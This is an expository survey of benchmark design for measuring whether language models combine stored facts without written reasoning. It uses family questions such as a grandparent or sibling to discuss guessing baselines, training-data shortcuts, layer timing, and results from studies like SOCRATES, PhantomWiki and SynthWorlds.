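Accepting any recorded grandparent or sibling as correct is fair, but it makes guessing easier. Tang and colleagues' trees each contain 26 people. A random guess among the 25 people other than Dana is right 4% of the time if one answer is correct, and 16% if four are. The guessing baseline should therefore be the number of accepted answers divided by the number of candidates, averaged over the questions.

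Asking for one particular grandparent, such as the maternal grandmother, avoids having several correct answers, but there is no equally simple term for one particular sibling. The tester can give each couple exactly two children if the families are invented, or ask for all the siblings and score the whole list if they are real. Calderon and colleagues used a language model with web search to look for questions with several answers, and dropped a fact if any question about it failed their checks.

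Full siblings share two parents, so a sibling question has two possible bridge entities. If the one-hop questions cover only Ines, the model might still reach Milo through Karl, Dana's father. The one-hop questions should cover both parents, or the invented family should list only one.

Surnames cause a different problem by making relatives easier to guess. If Dana's full name is Dana Marlow, another Marlow is a good guess for her sibling and often for her grandparent. If the data contains three other Marlows and one is correct, picking one at random works a third of the time. Scoring by word overlap makes this worse, because answering "Ruth Marlow" when the answer is "Vera Marlow" earns half the marks. Requiring the full name removes the partial credit, but the surname still makes the answer easier to guess.

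Zhu and colleagues drew each person's first, middle and last names at random from separate lists of 100, so relatives were no more likely than strangers to share a surname, and a model couldn't use surnames to guess who was related. A tester can't do this with real people, but can compare the model with a simple program that picks a random person with the same surname as the person in the question. It also helps to report a separate score for questions where the answer has a different surname, as a maternal grandparent often does.

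Some guesses depend on associations that are harder to predict. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for such guesses by deleting parts of each question. For example, the correct completion of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is Yoko Ono. They discarded this question if the model still answered Yoko Ono after "The spouse of the performer is", which suggests that it was naming someone popular, or after "The spouse of Imagine is", which suggests a direct association between the song and Ono. For each model, these tests removed roughly a tenth of the 82,020 questions.

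Only part of this method works for grandparents. Deleting Dana's name from "The parent of the parent of Dana is" still tests for popular answers. But deleting one "parent" leaves "The parent of Dana is", a sensible question whose answer is Ines. A model that strongly associates Dana with Vera could still answer "Ines" and pass the filter. It is better to ask for a relation that Vera doesn't have to Dana, such as aunt, and check whether the model still answers "Vera".

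All of these guesses succeed more often when there are few candidates. If a prompt names only Dana, Ines, Vera and Milo, a model that knows Ines is Dana's parent has just two names left for the grandparent. Adding more families of the same shape lowers the chance of a lucky guess. The families should span enough generations that grandparents also appear as somebody's child. Otherwise the model can pick a name that never appears as a child instead of following the chain.

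The baseline also has to account for the number of candidate answers and attempts. The 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* includes two-hop questions with three possible birth years. Its 8-billion-parameter transformers got about half of them right when the prompt contained no unrelated text. Guessing would get 33% right, so this result is much less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero. Allowing several attempts also raises the chance level. Ten independent guesses among 30 names include the right one 29% of the time.

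### How far apart the facts are

The two facts behind a question can be at three distances from each other in the training text:

- **Same sentence:** "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera."
- **Separate sentences of one document:** "Dana's parent is Ines" appears in one place and "Ines's parent is Vera" in another.
- **Separate documents:** one document links Dana to Ines, another links Ines to Vera, and no document mentions both Dana and Vera.

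Researchers sometimes call a test "multi-sentence", which could mean separate sentences of one document or separate documents. Suppose one sentence says that Ines is Dana's parent and another says that Vera is Ines's parent. If both sentences are in one document, Dana's name can still be in the model's context when it learns to predict "Vera". Training can then strengthen a direct association between Dana and Vera, and the model may later answer the grandparent question without using Ines. If the sentences are in separate documents, the two names never appear together in training, so the model has to connect them through what it has stored about Ines.

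Similar sentences can test different things depending on how they are grouped into training documents. Zhu and colleagues wrote one sentence per fact and put all the sentences about each invented family in a single paragraph, in shuffled order. Berglund and colleagues also used short sentences, but made each one a separate document and never put two celebrities in the same document. Balesni and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could combine new facts without writing out intermediate steps when the facts had shared a training document, but not when they came from separate ones.

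Training software often packs several short documents into one sequence, so Dana and Vera may appear in the same context even if the facts about them are in separate files. A tester can prevent this by blocking attention between documents or by keeping linked facts in separate sequences.

In ordinary writing, the facts behind a sibling question are usually closer together than those behind a grandparent question. A biography of Ines is likely to mention "her children, Dana and Milo", which puts the siblings in one sentence. The facts behind the grandparent question are more often in separate biographies, with Ines named as a parent in Dana's and Vera in Ines's. Sibling questions about real people may therefore be easier to answer by association, even though their logic involves a reversal.

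### Finding the bridge entity early enough

Almost all current language models are transformers, which compute each new piece of text in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. To compose an answer about Dana's grandparent latently, the model has to find Ines in one layer and then use that result to find Vera in a later one. If the layers that can retrieve Ines's parent come before the layer where the model finds Ines, it can't go back to them, so it may fail even if it knows both facts.

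Biran and colleagues looked for this sequence in six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They used Patchscopes, a technique that copies an internal state into an unrelated prompt, where the model generates a description of what the state represents. If the output describes John Lennon, the copied state contained information about him.

When the 40-layer version of Llama 2 answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9. For the song question, Lennon would appear at the word "Imagine" and Ono at the end of the prompt. Across the models, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the earlier position in 41% to 78% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may have used a shortcut, or Patchscopes may have failed to read the entity from the model's state.

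The bridge entity often appeared even when the final answer was wrong, so many failures must have happened after the model had found it. It appeared later before wrong answers than before right ones in only four of the six models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, it appeared at layer 11.9 on average before a wrong answer and at layer 8.9 before a right one.

Biran and colleagues then took an internal state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer and let the model continue, so that it could use its lower layers again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers to questions for which the model could recall both facts, depending on the model and the position in the prompt. The result supports the idea that the model had run out of suitable layers, but the percentages are upper limits because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success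 if any pair produced the right answer.

A model may find the bridge entity early and still fail to answer the question. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments with small models trained from scratch, the lower layers found the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers couldn't use it if the second fact had appeared in training only as a standalone fact. A looped model largely solved the problem because it runs the same layers twice, so the layers that retrieve single facts can also retrieve the second fact.

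*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a similar failure and a different remedy, which is to add training examples in which the input and output are the same entity, such as "Ines" followed by "Ines". This helps the model treat Ines as the same person when she is the answer to one step and the starting point of the next. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes reversal failures to a related weakness, in which the model doesn't combine what it learns about an entity in different roles into one concept.

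A latent sibling question can run into both problems, since the model must identify Ines in an early enough layer and then recall Milo from her, even though the training text names Milo first. A chain of thought removes the timing problem, because once the model has written "Ines", the name is fed back in at the first layer. The model still has to recall Milo from Ines, so one that learned only "Milo's parent is Ines" may answer the grandparent question when it writes out its steps and still fail the sibling question.

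## Tests on real facts and the effect of having read Wikipedia

A question about someone's grandparent takes two hops in DBpedia, which has no relation linking a grandchild directly to a grandparent. A language model trained on Wikipedia may need only one, because DBpedia's facts come mainly from infoboxes, while the model was trained on the full articles, which often name the grandparent outright.

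The Bush family is an easy example. Two triples lead from a US president to his grandfather:

- (George W. Bush, parent, George H. W. Bush)
- (George H. W. Bush, parent, Prescott Bush)

A model that answers "Prescott Bush" when asked for George W. Bush's grandfather may have combined two facts, going through George H. W. Bush, or it may have memorised the answer from Wikipedia. The article on Prescott Bush, a US senator, opens by identifying him as the father of President George H. W. Bush and the grandfather of President George W. Bush. Sibling questions have the same problem, because the article on Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, identifies him as George W. Bush's brother.

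The sentence about Prescott Bush puts the grandfather first, so the reversal curse would make it less useful for a question that starts from the grandson. The Bush family is so famous that the training text almost certainly states the relationship in both orders. For an obscure family, the text may contain only one such sentence, and its word order could determine whether a model can use the stored answer.

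The names of a grandparent and grandchild often appear on the same page, even if no sentence there mentions a grandparent. The infobox for George H. W. Bush, the bridge entity, lists both his parents and his children, so Prescott and George W. appear a few lines apart. An infobox that lists several children does the same for siblings. The facts used to generate a family question therefore also tend to put its head entity and its answer on the same page.

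### When reading Wikipedia became a problem

Researchers running early tests of stored knowledge had no reason to mind that a model had read Wikipedia. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave models statements with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly they ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. People had extracted some of the facts from Wikipedia by hand. Others were Wikidata triples that a program had matched to Wikipedia sentences, covering 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each.

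Five of the six models had trained on text from Wikipedia. One was the larger version of BERT, a Google model trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. It did about as well as a conventional program that extracted triples from sentences already known to contain the facts, even though that program had help matching names. Petroni and colleagues also scored a simple baseline that always favoured the most common answers for a relation, which shows how well guessing alone could do.

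All of these were one-hop tests, and the model had learned each fact from a Wikipedia sentence that stated it. But in a test of whether a model can combine facts, a sentence that states the combined fact is a confound, because the model could have recalled the answer from that sentence, and we can't tell from the score whether it recalled the answer or composed it.

Repetition makes the confound worse. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight when training GPT-3, so the model was trained on the English edition about 3.4 times. Pretraining data also includes many sites that republish Wikipedia articles, as well as obituaries and family-history sites that repeat the same relationships in other words. Deduplication software catches exact copies more reliably than reworded ones.

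Knowledge bases are also on the web. DBpedia has a public page for each entity, listing the triples that start from it or lead to it. If Dana's family were in DBpedia, the page for Ines would list Vera as her parent and Dana and Milo as her children. If a crawler saved this page for training, the model would get all four names in one document that doesn't mention grandparents. Developers often filter out pages that don't look like ordinary prose, so a given model may never have been trained on such pages. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check.

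Famous names cause a further problem when testers measure latent composability, which includes only questions for which the model knows both single facts. Models know more about famous people, so more of the questions about them are included. Suppose a set has grandparent questions about 200 famous families and 800 obscure ones, and the model knows both parent facts for 180 of the famous families and 20 of the obscure ones. Famous families are 20% of the set but 90% of the questions that count, and they are also the families whose grandparents the model has most likely read about. The check on single facts is still necessary, but it raises the share of questions that the model could answer from memory.

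### Odd combinations of facts about celebrities

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tried to avoid stored answers by choosing unusual combinations of facts. Their question set, Compositional Celebrities, joins a celebrity's birthplace or year of birth to a fact about that place or year. One question asks who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. Both facts are easy to find, but few people have reason to write them down together. When GPT-3 could answer correctly about each fact separately, it still got about 40% of the combined questions wrong, and this share did not shrink in larger versions of the model.

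Researchers later audited the set against Dolma, a public pretraining collection from the Allen Institute for AI. They looked for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer, and found such documents for 85.3% of the question-answer pairs. Many of the answers are facts about countries, such as a capital or a currency, and a long article about a celebrity can easily mention their home country's capital for an unrelated reason.

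This percentage doesn't measure how many answers GPT-3 had stored, because GPT-3 is older than Dolma and a document can mention two names without connecting them. But GPT-3's training data and Dolma both draw heavily on web pages and Wikipedia, so the audit makes it hard to assume that the head entity and answer of an unusual question never appear in the same training document. If shortcuts helped GPT-3, some of its right answers were not composed, and it failed to combine known facts more often than the 40% figure suggests.

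### SOCRATES and its search through 4.8 billion documents

The same researchers, from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, built a stricter question set called SOCRATES, which they released in 2024 and revised in 2025. It has 7,232 cases, each pairing a two-hop question with the one-hop questions it combines.

To illustrate the shortcuts they wanted to exclude, they use a question that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could answer without working out the year, because Johansson is American and her name appears beside "United States" in many documents. It could also guess the United States because that country has hosted the Games several times.

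To deal with the first route, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public pretraining collections and removed any question whose head entity and answer appeared together in the same document. This is much stricter than checking that no sentence states the answer, since it also removes pairs that a model could have linked by association.

For the second route, they removed questions that models could guess without the full information, including those answerable from only part of the question. They had also chosen relations carefully, because many natural combinations would leave almost nothing after the search.

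They then tested 41 models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, had a latent composability of 7.6%. With a chain of thought, it answered 92.8% correctly. The facts were the same in both conditions, so the low latent score can't be due to missing knowledge or confusing questions. GPT-4o could combine the facts if it wrote down the bridge entity, but it rarely did so without writing it down.

Without the controls, measured latent composability was about three times as high. For example, a model that scored 24% in a test without them might score only 8% on questions without shortcuts.

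The kind of bridge entity mattered even more. The best models reached a latent composability of about 80% when it was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. An overall figure like GPT-4o's 7.6% therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions in the set and is not a general rate at which the model combines facts.

This gap has several possible explanations, which the test doesn't separate. Writing about a person mentions their country constantly, and their name often reveals it, so a model may find the country in an early layer and have plenty of layers left to find the second fact. A year of birth is harder to infer from other information. There are also only about 200 countries, and the training text links each of them to many other facts, whereas few documents start from a year such as 1984 and list what happened then.

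A model that guesses "Spain" from a Spanish name and then recalls Spain's anthem would not be taking a shortcut in the sense used here, because it would still go through the bridge entity. But it would have recalled only one fact, so some successes with countries may be easier than those that require recalling two.

Further evidence suggests that the successes involve real composition. The researchers used Patchscopes, the technique that turns a model's internal state into words, to look for the bridge entity. It appeared more often for the types of question with higher latent composability. We would expect this if the models were using the bridge entity, but finding it inside a model doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

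They also tested versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in pretraining. Latent two-hop answering emerged as pretraining went on, so models can learn it from ordinary text without special exercises, though they may need a great deal of text. *Physics of Language Models* reports that, even with the facts supplied in the prompt, the ability barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters after training on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), and that 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt mostly removed it.

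### What the search misses and what it wrongly removes

A search for names can miss a stored answer because it may overlook nicknames, other spellings and documents in other languages. It also covers only text that the researchers have, which includes OLMo's public training text but not GPT-4o's. The 4.8 billion documents used in place of GPT-4o's training text probably overlap with it but certainly aren't identical to it, so a few of GPT-4o's successes could still come from pages outside the search.

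The opposite error, in which the search removes a good question, is probably more common. Two names can appear in the same document for no relevant reason, for instance in a long list of university graduates. A page about Dana might also mention another Vera who is no relation.

Questions with common answers are the most likely to be removed. Almost any well-known person appears in some document with "United States", so very few questions with that answer remain. The questions that are left have rarer answers and, often, less famous head entities. They may be harder to answer latently even if the model can recall each fact on its own, because it may recall the facts in later layers. A low score on SOCRATES could therefore understate how often models combine facts about familiar things. This doesn't affect the comparison between latent answering and chain of thought, because both use the same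 questions.

Few family questions remain after this kind of search, because the bridge entity usually has a Wikipedia article, which is likely to mention both the head entity and the answer. If the article doesn't, a family-history page may well mention both. Sibling questions are even less likely to remain.

The search removes questions about famous families, so the few that remain tend to be about obscure ones, and the check on single facts then removes most of these. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 grandparent questions and the search leaves 50. If the model knows both parent facts for ten of them and answers two correctly, its latent composability is 20%, but one more lucky answer would raise it to 30%.

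A tester could relax the rule and remove only documents in which a sentence states the relationship. This would keep more families, but someone would have to recognise every way of stating it, from "granddaughter of Vera" to "Vera's three grandchildren, Dana among them". It would also keep every question that a model could answer by associating two names.

Another option is to keep the family relation but ask about something unrelated to the family. "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Dana's mother was born?" uses a parent fact, a date and a prize winner. A model is much less likely to have stored the answer to this than to a grandparent question. However, the question is harder because it needs three hops instead of two, and it no longer tests whether the model can work out who Dana's grandparent is.

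### Facts that nobody would write together

The LessWrong post that discussed the "17th US president" took this approach further in January 2026. Its author wrote a program to join facts from unrelated subjects instead of searching training text. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The bridge entity is a number, and no one had a reason to write about that element as an answer to a question about Tesla.

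Every chain in this set starts from a question whose answer is a whole number, such as someone's age at death, an element's atomic number, or a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The program then inserts that number, X, into a template for a second question, such as which state was the Xth to join the United States, which element has atomic number X, or who won a certain award in the year 1900 + X. The awards include several Nobel Prizes, Oscars for acting, and Miss America. The Nobel questions cover only years with a single winner, so that each has one right answer.

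Some templates add another hop by asking for a state's motto, flower or number of counties, or for an award winner's birth year or birthday (only the day of the month). The program leaves out the birthdays of Miss America winners because models often can't recall them. It never uses the same type of template twice in one question, which prevents circular questions such as which element has the atomic number of oxygen.

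The author checked the single facts with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. It answered 99.7% of them correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so the questions are clear and a strong model can recall nearly all the facts. A weaker model may not recall them all, so its wrong answers to the full questions could come from missing facts or from failing to combine them.

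Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best latent results, correctly answering 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

The 5% limit on guessing applied to the intermediate answers as well as the final ones, so guessing can't explain Gemini's scores. But guessing is a good explanation for GPT-4's three-hop score, and Opus 4's 7% is only slightly above the limit.

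These results used filler, which here means that the prompt continued after the question with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they raised the scores considerably:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

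The extra numbers give a transformer many more positions to compute at before it answers, but no more layers for sequential steps. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Whatever the exact reason, a score without filler can underestimate what a model can do silently.

Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the author wrote the start of the model's reply to make it answer directly, and also gave it 20 worked examples. Any response that came back with reasoning counted as wrong. However, the service that relayed the responses might have left out some of the reasoning, in which case the model's scores would not all be latent.

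The author put the probability that this had greatly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. One reason is that Gemini did no better than chance on four-hop questions, which should be easy with written reasoning. Responses were also limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning, and raising the limit didn't change the results much. On the other hand, the strict scoring and odd format may have made Gemini look worse than it is.

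The choice of facts also affects scores, and the effect differs between models. On a subset of facts that the author expected to be more familiar, mostly about elements and US states, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The author suspected, with low confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the subset left out. A ranking of models on one set may therefore partly reflect which subjects they know best.

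### Recalling two facts at once or one after the other

The same author used related questions to separate two difficulties. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. As a test, he proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

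Gao's question had been public for three years, so a model could have memorised its answer. The author therefore generated new questions of the same kind, for which memorising Gao's would not help. On questions asking for the sum of an atomic number and an age at death, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.5% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.1%.

A sum doesn't need a bridge entity, because the model can look up the numbers for uranium and Euler at the same time and add them. When the author asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, the model had to do another lookup after the addition. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3% on these questions, compared with 89.0% and 85.7% on a broader set of plain sums.

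Opus 4.5 therefore had little trouble recalling two facts silently or calculating with them. It had more difficulty using the result to find something else, which fits the evidence that a model can run out of suitable layers. A question with two facts is also not necessarily a two-hop question, so a test made up of sums would make latent composition look much better than one made up of chains.

These questions lack the protection that SOCRATES gets from its search. Some page may well mention both Nikola Tesla and the element that is the answer. But a model would gain little from that association, since Tesla's name appears near the names of many elements and nothing marks one of them as the answer. When a chain runs through arbitrary numbers, people have no reason to connect its two ends. That may be nearly as good a control as a search, and it doesn't remove common answers, but it depends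 on the author's judgement about what people write.

The best models in the SOCRATES tests scored only about 5% when the bridge entity was a year. A little over a year later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on the newer set's chains through numbers. Part of this difference is probably real progress, since GPT-4's 9.7% on the newer set is close to GPT-4o's score on SOCRATES. But filler, worked examples and different facts also contribute, and nobody has separated their effects by running the same models on both sets in the same way.

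Results on ordinary chains from Wikidata are just as hard to classify as memorised or composed. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) found that recent open models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory when they knew both facts. However, the check for shortcuts looked for direct links in Wikidata, not for documents that mention both ends of the chain.

### GPT-6 Astra and longer chains

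Later in 2026, a LessWrong post called *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its author wrote 24 new prompts, so neither model is likely to have memorised an answer to any of them. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any of these answers.

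Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt, and often far better. One question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly every time, and Sol never did. When a longer version described Japan by its flag instead of naming sake, Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right once in 20 attempts.

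Another group of prompts shows what happens as a chain grows. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name a city's airport bears. The prompts differ only in how they identify the city:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
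| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four questions have the same answer. If Astra had just been guessing that element, its accuracy should have stayed about the same as the descriptions became longer. The fall from 100% to 20% suggests that it was working through the chain and sometimes making mistakes. The step from 70% to 62% means little because it is a difference of four answers out of 50.

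Many answers to one prompt also provide less evidence than the same number of answers to different prompts. A model that makes a lucky association may repeat it 20 times and score 100%, so the effective size of the test is closer to 24 questions than to 540. The author describes the test as unsystematic. Surnames have a narrow range of lengths, so only a handful of elements are plausible answers, and Sol's 30% on the shortest version could include some guessing. The post gives no separate scores for the single facts, so Sol may have failed some questions because it didn't know the facts.

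Even so, a gap between 0% and 100% on several newly written questions is hard to attribute to chance. The author roughly estimates that Astra can handle chains of four or five hops that include some fairly rare facts, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra probably wasn't using hidden written reasoning, since it failed some questions that such reasoning would make easy. Both models also failed a cipher puzzle on every attempt.

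The post suggests that Astra's design may be the reason. It describes Astra as a looped transformer, like the small models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments that could reuse their layers to retrieve the second fact. Looping could help in the same way with each additional hop. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent overall. The two models differ in size, training and design, so comparing them can't settle this. Finding out how much the loop contributes would require a looped and an unlooped model trained on the same text.

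## Tests with the facts in the prompt and the names changed

A tester who asks about real facts can make a stored answer unlikely, but can rarely rule it out. Inventing the names does rule it out. Here is the Bush family again, with all three men renamed:

```
Tarn's parent is Oskel.
Oskel's parent is Brume.
Who is Tarn's grandparent?
```

Memorising the name of George W. Bush's grandfather doesn't help a model here, because no training text connects Tarn to Brume. The training data also doesn't include who Tarn's parent is or who that person's parent is, so the prompt has to supply both facts.

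This design tests whether a model can combine facts, without testing recall. A high score shows that the model can combine facts it has just read, which may be much easier than combining facts stored in its weights. A low score can't come from missing knowledge, but the model may have failed to find the right sentences in a long prompt. One-hop questions are still useful for checking that it can find them.

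Invented names don't prevent guessing, so a good test still adds other families as decoys.

### Families made to order

The idea predates today's large models. For *CLUTRR*, Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that invents a family, picks two of its members and selects a chain of facts connecting them. Crowd workers turned short chains into stories, and the program joined these into longer ones. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and then phones his brother, Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son, Jim. The model has to work out how Brett and Jim are related.

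The answer to a CLUTRR question is therefore a relation rather than a person. For Dana's family, the question would name Dana and Vera, and the answer would be "grandmother". The names come at random from a list of 300 common English first names, so they reveal only gender. Knowing the gender still makes guessing easier, because it rules out about half of the kinship words.

The researchers trained models on some stories and tested them on others with new wording, new combinations of rules or longer chains. Language models of the time, such as BERT, did much worse than a network that received the facts as symbols, so reading the stories was probably at least part of the difficulty. Crowd workers with limited time got over 70% right on chains of two or three facts, but only 40% to 50% on longer ones. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved every example. Newer models can attempt the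 stories without training on them, and *PBEBench* (2025) reports fairly small differences between the open models it tried, which limits CLUTRR's use for comparing them.

A fixed set of stories can also end up in later training data. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by publishing a generator that creates a new population for each test. The generator builds family trees by repeatedly giving someone a parent or a child, then adds random friendships. Each person gets a name, a birth date that fits the family, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies. Templates turn these facts into a short article about each person, with sentences like "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The researchers also tried having a language model write the articles, but it made factual errors.

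A small grammar generates the questions by nesting relations, as in "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" A program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, then works out every correct answer. The generator's record of its invented world is complete, so it avoids the problem of missing grandparents in DBpedia.

PhantomWiki's articles list parents, children and siblings outright. If Dana had an article, it would list Milo as her sibling, so the sibling question would take one step and the grandparent question two. Finding a nephew also takes two steps, and finding a second cousin takes five.

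Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o in several ways. It could answer directly, write a chain of thought, or work as an agent that looks up one article at a time. The scores are F1 percentages for the list of names or other answers it gave:

| Method | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles in the prompt, direct answer | 27 | 17 | too long |
| All articles in the prompt, chain of thought | 51 | 41 | too long |
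| Agent looking up articles | 39 | 37 | 37 |

These averages cover questions that need from one step to more than ten, so they don't mean that GPT-4o failed most two-step questions. With all the articles in the prompt, the models scored nearly 100% on the easiest questions. Scores fell as the number of steps rose, and for most models they fell faster when the model answered directly.

Population size has a separate effect. Going from 50 people to 500 adds text to search through without making the chains longer, and it lowered GPT-4o's score by about ten points with either kind of prompt. At 5,000 people, the articles no longer fit in the prompt. The agent's score hardly changed, but a method that searched only once, before any reasoning, scored about 10%. A question about the nephew of David's friend doesn't contain the friend's name, so a search based on the question is unlikely to find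 the friend's article.

### One world under two sets of names

A model may score low on questions about invented people because the questions are too difficult, or because it does worse without the background knowledge it usually has. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities by building the same world twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Each version has 6,290 documents, based on about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata.

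Careless renaming can give the original away or produce nonsense. If Tokyo becomes "Torioka", the name still suggests Japan. If a university gets the name of a bank, the text stops making sense. The program therefore gives each thing a name of the right type and changes related names to match. When Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. It moves all dates by 39 years, which keeps parents older than their children. The researchers also left out figures such as heights and populations, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify a mountain as Everest.

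A language model wrote the documents from the invented version of the facts, and the program then put the real names back. This order prevented the model from adding things it remembered about the real people and places. As a final check, the researchers told a model that each page described something real under a false name and asked it to guess what. They discarded every page whose subject it identified.

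The test has 1,200 pairs of matching questions, each needing two to four documents. These are the F1 scores for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which could reason in writing before it answered:

| What the model had | Real names | Invented names | Advantage of real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Documents from a single search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
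| Documents from repeated searches while reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Ten documents, including all the necessary ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The top row shows that the renaming worked, since the model could answer almost nothing about the invented world from memory. In the bottom row, real names no longer give an advantage. GPT-5-mini scored two points higher with invented names, which could be chance, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better with them, by 80.3 to 75.4. Gu and colleagues suggest that what a model remembers about real names can distract it from the text.

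The bottom row is also good evidence that renaming people and places doesn't make the reasoning harder. A tester who changes the names and supplies the facts can therefore blame a low score on something other than the new names, at least when the model is allowed to write out its steps.

When a model has to search for documents, real names give it an advantage partly because the search finds more of the documents it needs. A single search put 56% of the necessary documents among its top five results with real names, and 45% with changed names. The search system used a language model to index the documents, and that model's knowledge of real names may have helped. A test that makes a model search for its facts is therefore less protected from prior knowledge than one that puts them all in the prompt.

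Prior knowledge also helped in a second task, following links from one page to a target page. Even when it could read the full text of each page, GPT-5-mini reached the target 52% of the time with real names and 31% with invented ones. With real names, its written reasoning often mentioned people or places that had not appeared on any page it had visited. Knowing roughly where a link leads helps here, so the current page's text doesn't replace what the model remembers.

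### Changing the words for relations

SynthWorlds changes names but keeps ordinary words such as "parent". A tester might replace those too, so that a model can't rely on familiar phrases about families. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) measured how this affects scores, using 500 invented family graphs and two versions of the question about each.

In one ordinary version, Ben is a parent of Eric, Julia and Ben are siblings, and the task is to name Julia's relationship to Eric. The answer is "aunt". The other version first defines every made-up word it uses: nuk(x, y) means x is a parent of y, and wug(x, y) means x and y are siblings. The facts then become nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). The people, their genders, the question and the answer stay the same.

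Every model answered without written reasoning, and every one did worse with the made-up words:

| Model | Ordinary words | Made-up words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 |

Some of the gap for Qwen3.8-27B comes from the scoring. It often gave answers outside the list of 15 accepted terms, such as "grandchild" instead of "grandson" or "granddaughter", and did so more often in the made-up version. When it used an accepted term, it was right 82% of the time with ordinary words and 57% with made-up ones, though these percentages cover different sets of questions. The other three models nearly always used an accepted term, so the scoring can't explain their gaps.

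The size of the gap also depends on the relation. On the 68 questions about grandchildren, the closest to Dana's grandparent question, both Gemma models lost only two answers overall and Qwen3.8-Max lost one. On questions about great-aunts and great-uncles, the gap was 52 points for Gemma 4 26B and 32 points for both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-Max. Without those questions, Qwen3.8-Max's overall gap shrinks to 1.4 points, which could be chance.

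In one example, Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is how Adam is related to Iris. With ordinary words, all four models answered "son-in-law". With made-up words, three of them answered "husband", which is Adam's relationship to Kevin. They seem to have applied one definition correctly, then either failed to take the second step or answered about the wrong person. Pashby doesn't treat this example as typical.

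The gap doesn't show that the models are unable to combine facts in unfamiliar words. When the three smaller models could use up to 512 tokens of reasoning, their scores for the two versions differed by at most 1.2 points, mainly because reasoning greatly raised their scores with the made-up words. The form of the answer also affects the gap. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 35.6 points on a harder set of graphs. Listing the accepted kinship terms in the prompt cut this to 4.0, and asking for a letter that stood for the term cut it to 0.4. Qwen3.8-27B even did better with made-up words once it had the list.

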